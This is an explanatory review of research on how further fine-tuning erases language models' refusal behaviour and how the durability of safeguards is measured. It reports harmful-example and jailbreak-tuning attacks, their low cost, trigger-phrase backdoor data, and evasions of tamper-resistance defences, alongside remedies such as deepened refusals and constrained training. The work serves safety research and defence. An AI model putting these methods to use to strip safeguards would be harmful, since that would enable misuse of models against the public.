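# Which training choices make a language model's dispositions survive adversarial fine-tuning

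## What further training can undo

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Developers train the model by running examples through it and adjusting the weights so that its predictions fit the examples better. Companies and researchers routinely train a finished model further on a small dataset of their own, for example to make it better at legal drafting or customer service. This is called fine-tuning, and it can also undo what earlier training achieved. Much of the concern is about dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests or being honest. Some dispositions vanish after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, but it takes a great deal of work to change other things a model has learned,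 or to teach it some things it never learned.

Two models with equal test scores at release can differ in how well they retain what they learned after further training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models (135 million weights in the main experiments) on general web text, then on text about music until they stopped improving, then on text about chemistry. They varied how much of the music text was included in the first step. Before the chemistry training, all the models predicted music text about equally well. Afterward, the models with early exposure retained more of that ability. Because the models were small and the experiments measured skill in a subject, the result does not show how to make refusal last.

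### How training changes a model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of general text and gains most of its facts and skills. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected or synthetic documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 500 billion tokens (word fragments) for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses; preference optimization, which favours the better-liked of two responses; and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Models usually learn to refuse requests only in post-training, from far less data than the earlier stages use.

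The basic operation is the same throughout. Let θ stand for all the weights and L_B(θ) for the loss on the current data B, a number that is high when the model predicts B badly. One training step is

θ_new = θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

The gradient ∇L_B records how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model learned earlier. If it once learned some other behaviour A, a small step on B changes the loss on A by roughly

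−η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

When the gradients for A and B point in similar directions, training on B improves A. When they are at right angles, A barely changes, and when they oppose each other, A gets worse. How well the model retains A therefore depends on both the new data and the weights that earlier training produced.

Full fine-tuning applies such steps to every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with thin matrices of width 8 trains about 65,000. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained weights on the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, a saving that has made fine-tuning large models cheap.

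A smaller change to a model often does less damage to its general abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on 20 billion tokens of code scored 0.617 on earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning, though the two methods were almost level in mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that it forgot more at high learning rates. LoRA does little to protect refusal, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after LoRA training on harmful examples, between 72% and 79% of attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

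### Losing a disposition, losing knowledge, and withholding it

Suppose that after further training, a model no longer explains how a certain virus spreads. It may have lost the knowledge, acquired a broad disposition to decline questions about dangerous biology, or become less likely to produce this one piece of knowledge when asked, even though it is still stored in the weights. Similarly, a model that begins to answer harmful questions may have learned something new, or may have stopped holding back something it learned in pretraining.

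When a model fails to answer questions about a subject, its answers can't show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Retraining gives better evidence. If a few steps bring a fact back, much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the fact was probably there all along. This matters for making safeguards last, because changing a model's willingness to answer takes an attacker much less work than teaching it the subject.

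### Who can retrain a model

Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data by someone who does not intend to change the model's safety behaviour. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training intended to remove a safeguard or restore a suppressed ability. Anyone who can train the model can do either, including its developer, whose later rounds of post-training may disturb what earlier rounds put in place.

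Outsiders can download an open-weight model and train it however they like on their own machines, or they can upload examples to a fine-tuning service and have the provider do the training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes Inkling, a model whose weights are public and which customers can also adapt on Thinking Machines' service, Tinker. Tinker trains with LoRA on the company's own computers, as The Decoder reported, and it started with open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba.

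The second route has narrowed for closed models. OpenAI stopped accepting self-serve fine-tuning jobs from new organisations on 7 May 2026 and from less active customers in July, and it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. The provider of a closed model can also inspect the fine-tuning data or refuse a customer. Nobody can take back open weights once people have downloaded them, which is why *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls removing safeguards from open models irreversible, as well as far cheaper.

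### The demonstrations of 2023

In October 2023 two groups showed how little further training it took to undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, before and after further training in their experiments.

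| Further training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Harmless instructions, first dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Harmless instructions, second dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Harmless questions about images | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

(The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own standing instruction to the model.)

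The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama. Neither model had seen the test instructions in training, so each had learned a general readiness to comply rather than particular answers. Filtering the uploaded data would not have been enough, because ten examples with no harmful content, which the moderation tools did not flag, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%.

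The lower rows of the table are perhaps more surprising, since nobody in those runs was attacking the model. The damage was smaller, and it was worse in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that data consisting only of helpful answers may make it more likely to help with everything. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

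In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which took about one hour on a single graphics processor. They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm that they had left out of the training data. The original models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of these questions, and the fine-tuned models did so for between 98% and 99.5%. The training used only single exchanges in English, but the effect carried over to Chinese, French and longer conversations.

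Yang and colleagues also ran six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and comprehension. No model's average moved by more than 2.6 points, and the largest change was a gain. A hundred examples cannot teach a model about three areas of wrongdoing that the examples do not cover, so the models must have had the relevant knowledge from pretraining. The attack changed whether they would use it. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, 100 examples reversed the effect of about 100,000 pieces of safety data.

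Newer models have the same weakness. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the premise that a safety-trained model often refuses far less after ordinary training for a specialist field.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

A little training may reverse so much because fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's abilities alone and learns a "wrapper" on top of them, as Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. If pretraining gave the model an ability f, fine-tuning learns a small extra function g, and the model now outputs g(f(x)). The ability looks changed or gone from outside, but f is still there.

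Researchers tested this on networks small enough to examine in detail. One network learned to count how often given letters occur in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and was then fine-tuned to count *b*. The fine-tuning strings often had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could often get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, and it learned to do this. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the network went back to counting *a*. A simple linear readout of its internal activity could also recover the old count.

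In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to leave the twists out, and then reversed that fine-tuning. As a control, they taught twists to a model whose pretraining data contained none. Two of their three suppression methods barely worked, leaving twists in 31% to 69% of stories. The third gives the fairest comparison because it reduced twists to 12%, the same rate at which the control began. After 30 steps of retraining, the models suppressed by this third method wrote twists in 44% or 56% of stories, depending on the earlier learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the rates were 81% or 69% for the suppressed models and 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

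The suppressed ability returned faster than a new one could form, as the wrapper account predicts, though its advantage in this test was limited. The account also has exceptions, such as the counting networks, where a larger learning rate could alter the underlying computation when the data contained no shortcut. These are toy models, so their exact ratios are not reliable guides. Still, the account fits the 2023 attacks well. If refusal is a wrapper over knowledge from pretraining, removing it should be quick and leave general ability intact, which is what Yang and colleagues measured.

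### Forgetting by accident and by design

Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new. Psychologists described this tendency, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989 and 1990. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation that new updates overwrite the weights that encoded the old task, destroying knowledge that only retraining can restore.

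Knowledge that a network seems to lose during further training can partly return. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people whose details resembled those in set B. Recall of set A collapsed, but much of it came back as training on the new people continued, even though the network never saw set A again. A slow, lasting decline began only later.

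Their explanation starts from the fact that the network's internal representations of different people have something in common. Call the shared portion α. A step that teaches one new fact then also moves every old one, and early in fine-tuning the internal state h of each old fact moves approximately as

dh/dt = −α δ

where δ is the average error gradient over the new facts. All the old facts move together, towards the kind of answer the new data favour. That hides them but leaves their positions relative to one another nearly intact. The network also rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large common shift crowds out the details that tell one fact from another. The new facts eventually need those details too, and training then pulls the shift back. When the new answers were spread over both sets, there was no common shift and no recovery, just steady erosion. In a pretrained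 language model, Palit and colleagues could restore old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

A model that forgets may thus have lost access to what it learned, lost the knowledge itself, or partly both. These experiments concern facts, and refusal may not behave the same way. But they show that a bad score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the earlier training has left no trace.

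When ordinary users fine-tune a model, any loss of refusal is accidental. Their data have nothing to do with safety, so the damage depends on how the gradients for the new task and for refusal happen to line up, and most such users would gladly accept a training method that protects the old behaviour. The music-and-chemistry experiment of Feng and colleagues is about this sort of forgetting. An attacker, by contrast, deliberately picks data whose gradient works directly against refusal, leaves out any protective step, and, if they hold the weights, tries one method after another until something works. Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might also search for harmless datasets that happen to do the most damage, which would make the attack look like ordinary fine-tuning.

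A safeguard that survives typical fine-tuning may fail immediately against someone who is trying to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed attempts to build tamper-resistant safeguards and concluded that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo them. Their own models, pretrained without the dangerous material, resisted up to 10,000 steps because the attacker had to supply the missing knowledge.

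## How survival under fine-tuning is measured

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but that number means little without the conditions of the test. Safe ratings specify such conditions. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting claims about language models in the same way.

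Testers who claim that a behaviour is durable should report which behaviour they scored, what resources the attacker had, which attacks they tried, and how much general ability the model had left afterwards. The attacker's resources are hard to state precisely. A training step may average the gradient over 4 examples or over 64, so 1,000 steps can mean 4,000 examples or 64,000. Testers also count tokens, computing time or human effort, and an attack that is small by one measure may be large by another. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also think it unclear whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker for long.

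### Scores and curves

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers after the attack. Some testers replace the yes-or-no judgement with a grade between 0 and 1. Retention compares the model with its own starting point:

R(t) = (B(t) − c) / (B(0) − c)

Here B(t) is the score for the behaviour after t steps, and c is the score of a model with no trace of it. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests at release and 45% after the attack, and c is zero, its retention is 50%. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so c is 25% and a fall from 70% to 47.5% is also a retention of 50%.

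A single score of either kind can leave out most of the important information. For example, two hypothetical models, P and Q, behave identically at release. An attacker trains both and tests them during training.

| Steps | P refuses | P's general ability | Q refuses | Q's general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 81% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| 200 | 63% | 57% | 18% | 57% |
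| 1,000 | 18% | 30% | 18% | 57% |

Testers who looked only at the start and the end would find the same refusal rates for both models. But Q lost most of its refusals within 50 steps without losing any general ability, while P's refusal rate reached 18% only after it had lost half its general ability. This difference matters to an attacker who wants a model that complies and is still capable. If the attacker needs to keep at least 90% of the original ability, a score of 54%, the best model they can get from P in this table still refuses 63% of requests, while the best from Q refuses 18%. Plotting retained refusal against retained ability makes this difference easy to see. However, the curve can miss results between the measured checkpoints, and P might refuse less while keeping enough ability at some point between 200 and 1,000 steps.

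### TamperBench

Published defences are hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. Two attacks train the model on harmless text, to imitate accidental damage. Three train it on harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one with translated examples. Three more, called jailbreak-tuning, combine harmful examples with the sort of prompt trick that people use to talk a model out of refusing. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

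For each model and each of the eight training attacks, software tried 40 combinations of settings. The team discarded any run that cost the model more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Their measure of harm runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether the model complied with how specific and convincing its answer was. No model's worst result was below 0.74. Some of the results:

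| Model | Harm score after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the defence CRL | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the defence TAR | 0.76 |

One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. Two larger models were no more resistant in smaller trials, where harmful LoRA training raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

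Differences between the models are harder to interpret. Post-trained Qwen3 models scored slightly less harmful than their base versions, which have had only pretraining, while post-trained Llama 3 models scored more harmful than theirs. At most sizes, the attacked base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, so the post-trained versions seem to score higher mainly because they write better answers. Small models also look safer because they write worse answers. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under the harmful attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, yet their refusal rates were nearly equal. Scores also depend on the grader. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with one automatic grader and 0.62 with another.

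Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Their results also show that testing only a weak attack can make a defence look successful. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a tuned version of one defence, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, every version of the two defences they tuned this way had a harm score of at least 0.82.

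### TamperTest

TamperBench reports the worst point an attacker can reach. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the whole run instead, testing each model every 100 steps over a 500-step attack. At each test they compute

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Capability is average accuracy on three general tests. Safety is one minus accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The two are multiplied at each point in the run, so a model that is safe but no longer works scores low. For example, safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.1 give 0.09, while 0.5 for each gives 0.25. The final score is the area under the curve of this product over the run, evidently divided by the run's length, since the published values lie between 0 and 1.

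Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first of eleven models with 0.358, followed by Qwen3 1.7B with 0.334. A Llama 3 model scored 0.321 when defended by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The TAR model came last with 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). Several models got worse, partly recovered and then got worse again, which a test only at the end of the run would miss.

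The middle of this ranking deserves little weight. Changing the number of examples in each step moved the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022, more than four times its distance from the defended model. A more serious problem is that the score measures a model's average safety and ability during the attack without subtracting their starting values, so a model that never learned much biology would score well even if it didn't resist the attack. The undefended Llama model finished fifth, although it had no knowledge-removal safeguard to lose.

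TAR ranks last on TamperTest but has the lowest harm score in the TamperBench table. Both results can be right, because TamperTest fully counts the capability a model loses when the defence is applied, and TamperBench's 10% rule does not count it. The rule compares an attacked model with the same model just before the attack, when the TAR model already scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended original. An attacker might care only about the harm score, but a developer deciding whether to use the defence also needs to know how much capability it removes.

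### A developer attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the first of its open-weight models in this evidence to be released with a report of OpenAI's own fine-tuning attack on it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a risk assessment should include the changes malicious users could feasibly make by fine-tuning the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with expert staff, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

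Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% and preserved the model's general ability. Wallace and colleagues then asked how dangerous a fully compliant model could become with more training in biology and computer hacking.

Adversarial fine-tuning made gpt-oss somewhat more dangerous in biology, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more. The fine-tuned model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and trailed it on the others. On tests run with the outside organisation SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival. Training barely improved its hacking, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High risk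 level, and its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below it too. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than counting refusals on the model as shipped, and it specifies the attacker's resources. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge gaps in it, however. Their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They did not give the rival open models the same harmful training either, so they probably underestimated those models. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a serious risk.

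Few developers have published tests of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers of open models were rigorously testing them with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### How tests go wrong

Developers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and they may count small variations as separate attacks. Qi and colleagues found that the original evaluation of TAR listed 28 adversaries in biology, 20 of which used the same approach and data with different settings. LoRA fine-tuning defeated the defence but made up only two of the 28, so the average looked good. The worst result matters more for security than the average, because an attacker will use whatever works.

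Luck can mislead testers in the same way. The order in which a model sees its training examples is usually random, and some orders suit the attacker better than others. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a 20% success rate has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but testers who run it only once will most likely report that the defence held. Qi and colleagues repeated published attacks five times each with different random orders, and some attacks that had been reported as failures succeeded.

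An attacker may be able to get past a model's defences without training it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, took models defended against fine-tuning and attacked them with well-known methods that don't involve it. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people running a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

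Another mistake is to count a broken model as a safe one. A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence will not give anyone useful instructions, but it is no use to anyone else either. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, correct for this when they score attempts to remove dangerous biology knowledge. They take the drop in accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, subtract the drop in general ability, and divide by the largest drop possible before the model is merely guessing. In their experiments TAR lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.28, but it also lowered a weighted average of general tests by 0.38:

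(0.42 − 0.38) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.09

A perfect score would be 1. Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking that scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful material, lost only 0.01 of general ability and scored 0.96 before any attack. After the most effective attack, the model's WMDP accuracy was back to 0.66.

A test can also overstate how harmful a fine-tuned model is if it ignores lost ability. In TamperBench, when no limit was set on that loss, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with requests but may not have been able to give much real help.

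Multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of dangerous knowledge. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, which is what guessing would produce. When Qi and colleagues asked it the same questions in a chat format and read its written answers, its accuracy rose above 45%. The model had retained much of the biology even though it no longer picked the right letter. High scores can also mislead, because picking the right option is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. A model that OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned did well on written biology questions but fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

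Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do. Testers report the worst outcome among the attacks they tried, but an attacker can use any other, including ones not yet invented. A single attack that succeeds in 200 steps proves that the safeguard can fail that quickly, even if it survived 10,000 steps of other attacks. Results so far suggest that tests can greatly underestimate attackers. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the defences have fared much worse when outside teams attacked them.

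## Fixed refusals and reasoned refusals

A developer can train a model to refuse with a stock sentence that fits any harmful request, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", or with an answer that explains why the particular request is dangerous and suggests something safer. Both count as refusals in tests at release, but there is some evidence that further training erases stock refusals more easily than reasoned ones.

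Current models still tend to refuse bluntly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about 90% of their refusals were explicit and only 3% on average began with an explanation.

### Refusals a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 attacks, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

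To see where training had changed the model, they paired each instruction x with a harmful answer y and gave both to the aligned model and its base version. At each position k in the answer, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, given the part of the answer before it (y<k). The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y<k) / π_base(v | x, y<k) ]

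Here v runs over all possible next tokens, and π is the probability each model gives to each one. The divergence is zero when the models agree. If only two tokens were possible, and the aligned model gave them 90% and 10% while the base model gave them 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

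In a second test, the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned from pretraining that text beginning with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore improve test results by making such openings more likely while changing little else.

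Nothing in ordinary safety training discourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then stop to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for how it would continue one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the shortcut also arises because early tokens receive stronger gradients, since they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction.

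Fine-tuning attacks act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were largest at the start of the answer. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data can do damage in a similar way. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but examples in specialist datasets often start directly with the answer. The mismatch produces large gradients on the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues suspect these gradients also disturb the openings of refusals. This fits the timing seen in training on conversation summaries, where the attack success rate reached 22.1% within ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

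Later work suggests that much of the mechanism behind refusal survives such training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples and saw attack success rise from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. In one of these models, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal now grew larger. Supplying a fixed refusal opening cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing any weights. They also found that examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety did about as much damage as random examples or those with little conflict. Gradient conflict therefore probably doesn't fully explain accidental damage.

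### Deepening the refusal or protecting its opening

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to train the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They built 256 examples in which up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer are followed by a refusal. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's earlier answers. After this training, attacks that forced the model to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%.

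The second remedy changes the later fine-tuning instead. It limits how far training can move the model's predictions for the first five tokens and leaves the rest almost free. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token y_t in the training examples. The constrained version multiplies the gradient for that token by a weight:

w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t), where Δ_t = log π_aligned(y_t | x, y<t) − log π_θ(y_t | x, y<t)

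The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and π_θ is the model during training. π_θ starts out identical to the aligned model, so Δ_t is 0 and the weight is 1. The weight shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. If the probability of a compliant word rises from 1% to 10%, then with β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to about 0.02 and learning on that word almost stops. With β = 0.1, the value for later tokens, the weight is still about 0.89.

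The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after further training.

| Further training data | Original model, ordinary training | Deepened model, ordinary training | Original model, constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
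| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

(The third row shows the results when the test request included the trigger.)

Deepening the refusal protected the model well against harmless training but only partly against attacks. Bach and colleagues found a similar benefit on the same model. After harmless LoRA training, it scored 21.4 on a measure of harmful responses, where lower is safer. It scored 4.4 when it was given the recovery training first, the same as with their own more elaborate method.

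Models trained with the constraint resisted attacks much better, and further trials showed that the opening tokens mattered most. When Qi and colleagues applied the weak constraint to every token, 86.2% of attacks with harmful examples succeeded. Applying the strong constraint to every token cut this to 0.5%, but a model trained on mathematics this way solved only 2.1% of problems correctly, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training.

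Constrained training raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. For harmless data, adding only this warmup to ordinary training worked nearly as well, reducing attack success after training on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%. The warmup did nothing against harmful examples, and attacks still succeeded 89.4% of the time after training on them.

Only whoever runs the fine-tuning can impose the constraint, so it suits fine-tuning services but not open-weight models. Recovery training happens before release, so its effects are already in the released weights, but more than half of the attacks using harmful examples still succeeded.

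### Stock refusals as outliers

A stock refusal may also be weak because it has so little to do with the request. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to the harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

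They call such a pattern an outlier mode if it meets two conditions. The answers must be nearly the same whatever the request, and they must be unlikely according to the model as it was before safety training. They measure the second condition with perplexity:

PPL(r | x) = exp( −(1/|r|) Σ_t log p(r_t | x, r<t) )

Here r is the response, |r| is its length in tokens, and p is the earlier model's probability for each token. A perplexity of 10 means the response was about as hard for the earlier model to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens.

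If a fixed refusal is only a memorized string, a model should learn it the way it learns any other string. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, fluent sentence on an unrelated subject. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them for new harmful requests.

Fixed refusals and arbitrary fixed strings also produced similar gradients. The team used four harmful prompts to measure the gradient from each kind of answer in the model's output layer. Its size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with a general explanation, and 7.3 for natural responses written for each prompt. The natural responses required a much smaller change to the model, in a nearly unrelated direction. This small test covers a single layer and concerns how the model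 learns an answer, so it can't show by itself which answers a model will forget. The natural responses also differed from the stock ones in length and variety, not only in how closely they fitted the request.

### How much natural answers preserve

The team's method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), changes the answers a model learns to give to harmful requests, whereas character training aims at a model's traits and values across all its answers. The team has a chat model write the new answers, instructing it to analyse how and why the request is harmful. Chat models tend to give stock refusals even with this instruction, so the team first weakened that tendency in two of the three models that wrote answers. For Llama 3, this reduced the share of answers that opened with a conventional refusal from 93.9% to 0.2%.

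Zhang and colleagues then trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful ones were paired with stock refusals, a chat model's usual answers or NEST answers. They then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received a harmful answer before and after this last stage. The last column shows retention, the proportion of the model's safe behaviour that survived.

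| Model and safety answers | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual chat answers | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B, usual chat answers | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B, stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
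| Llama-3-8B, usual chat answers | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

(These rates count any answer graded 3 or more out of 5, so they are not comparable with the rates from the 2023 attacks, which count only the worst grade.)

NEST beat stock refusals on every model, before and after the extra training. But even with NEST, Mistral lost two thirds of its safe behaviour after training on harmless data, and then gave harmful answers to 70.1% of the requests. NEST's advantage over a chat model's usual answers comes partly from a better starting point, since the usual answers had higher retention on Qwen and the two were level on Mistral.

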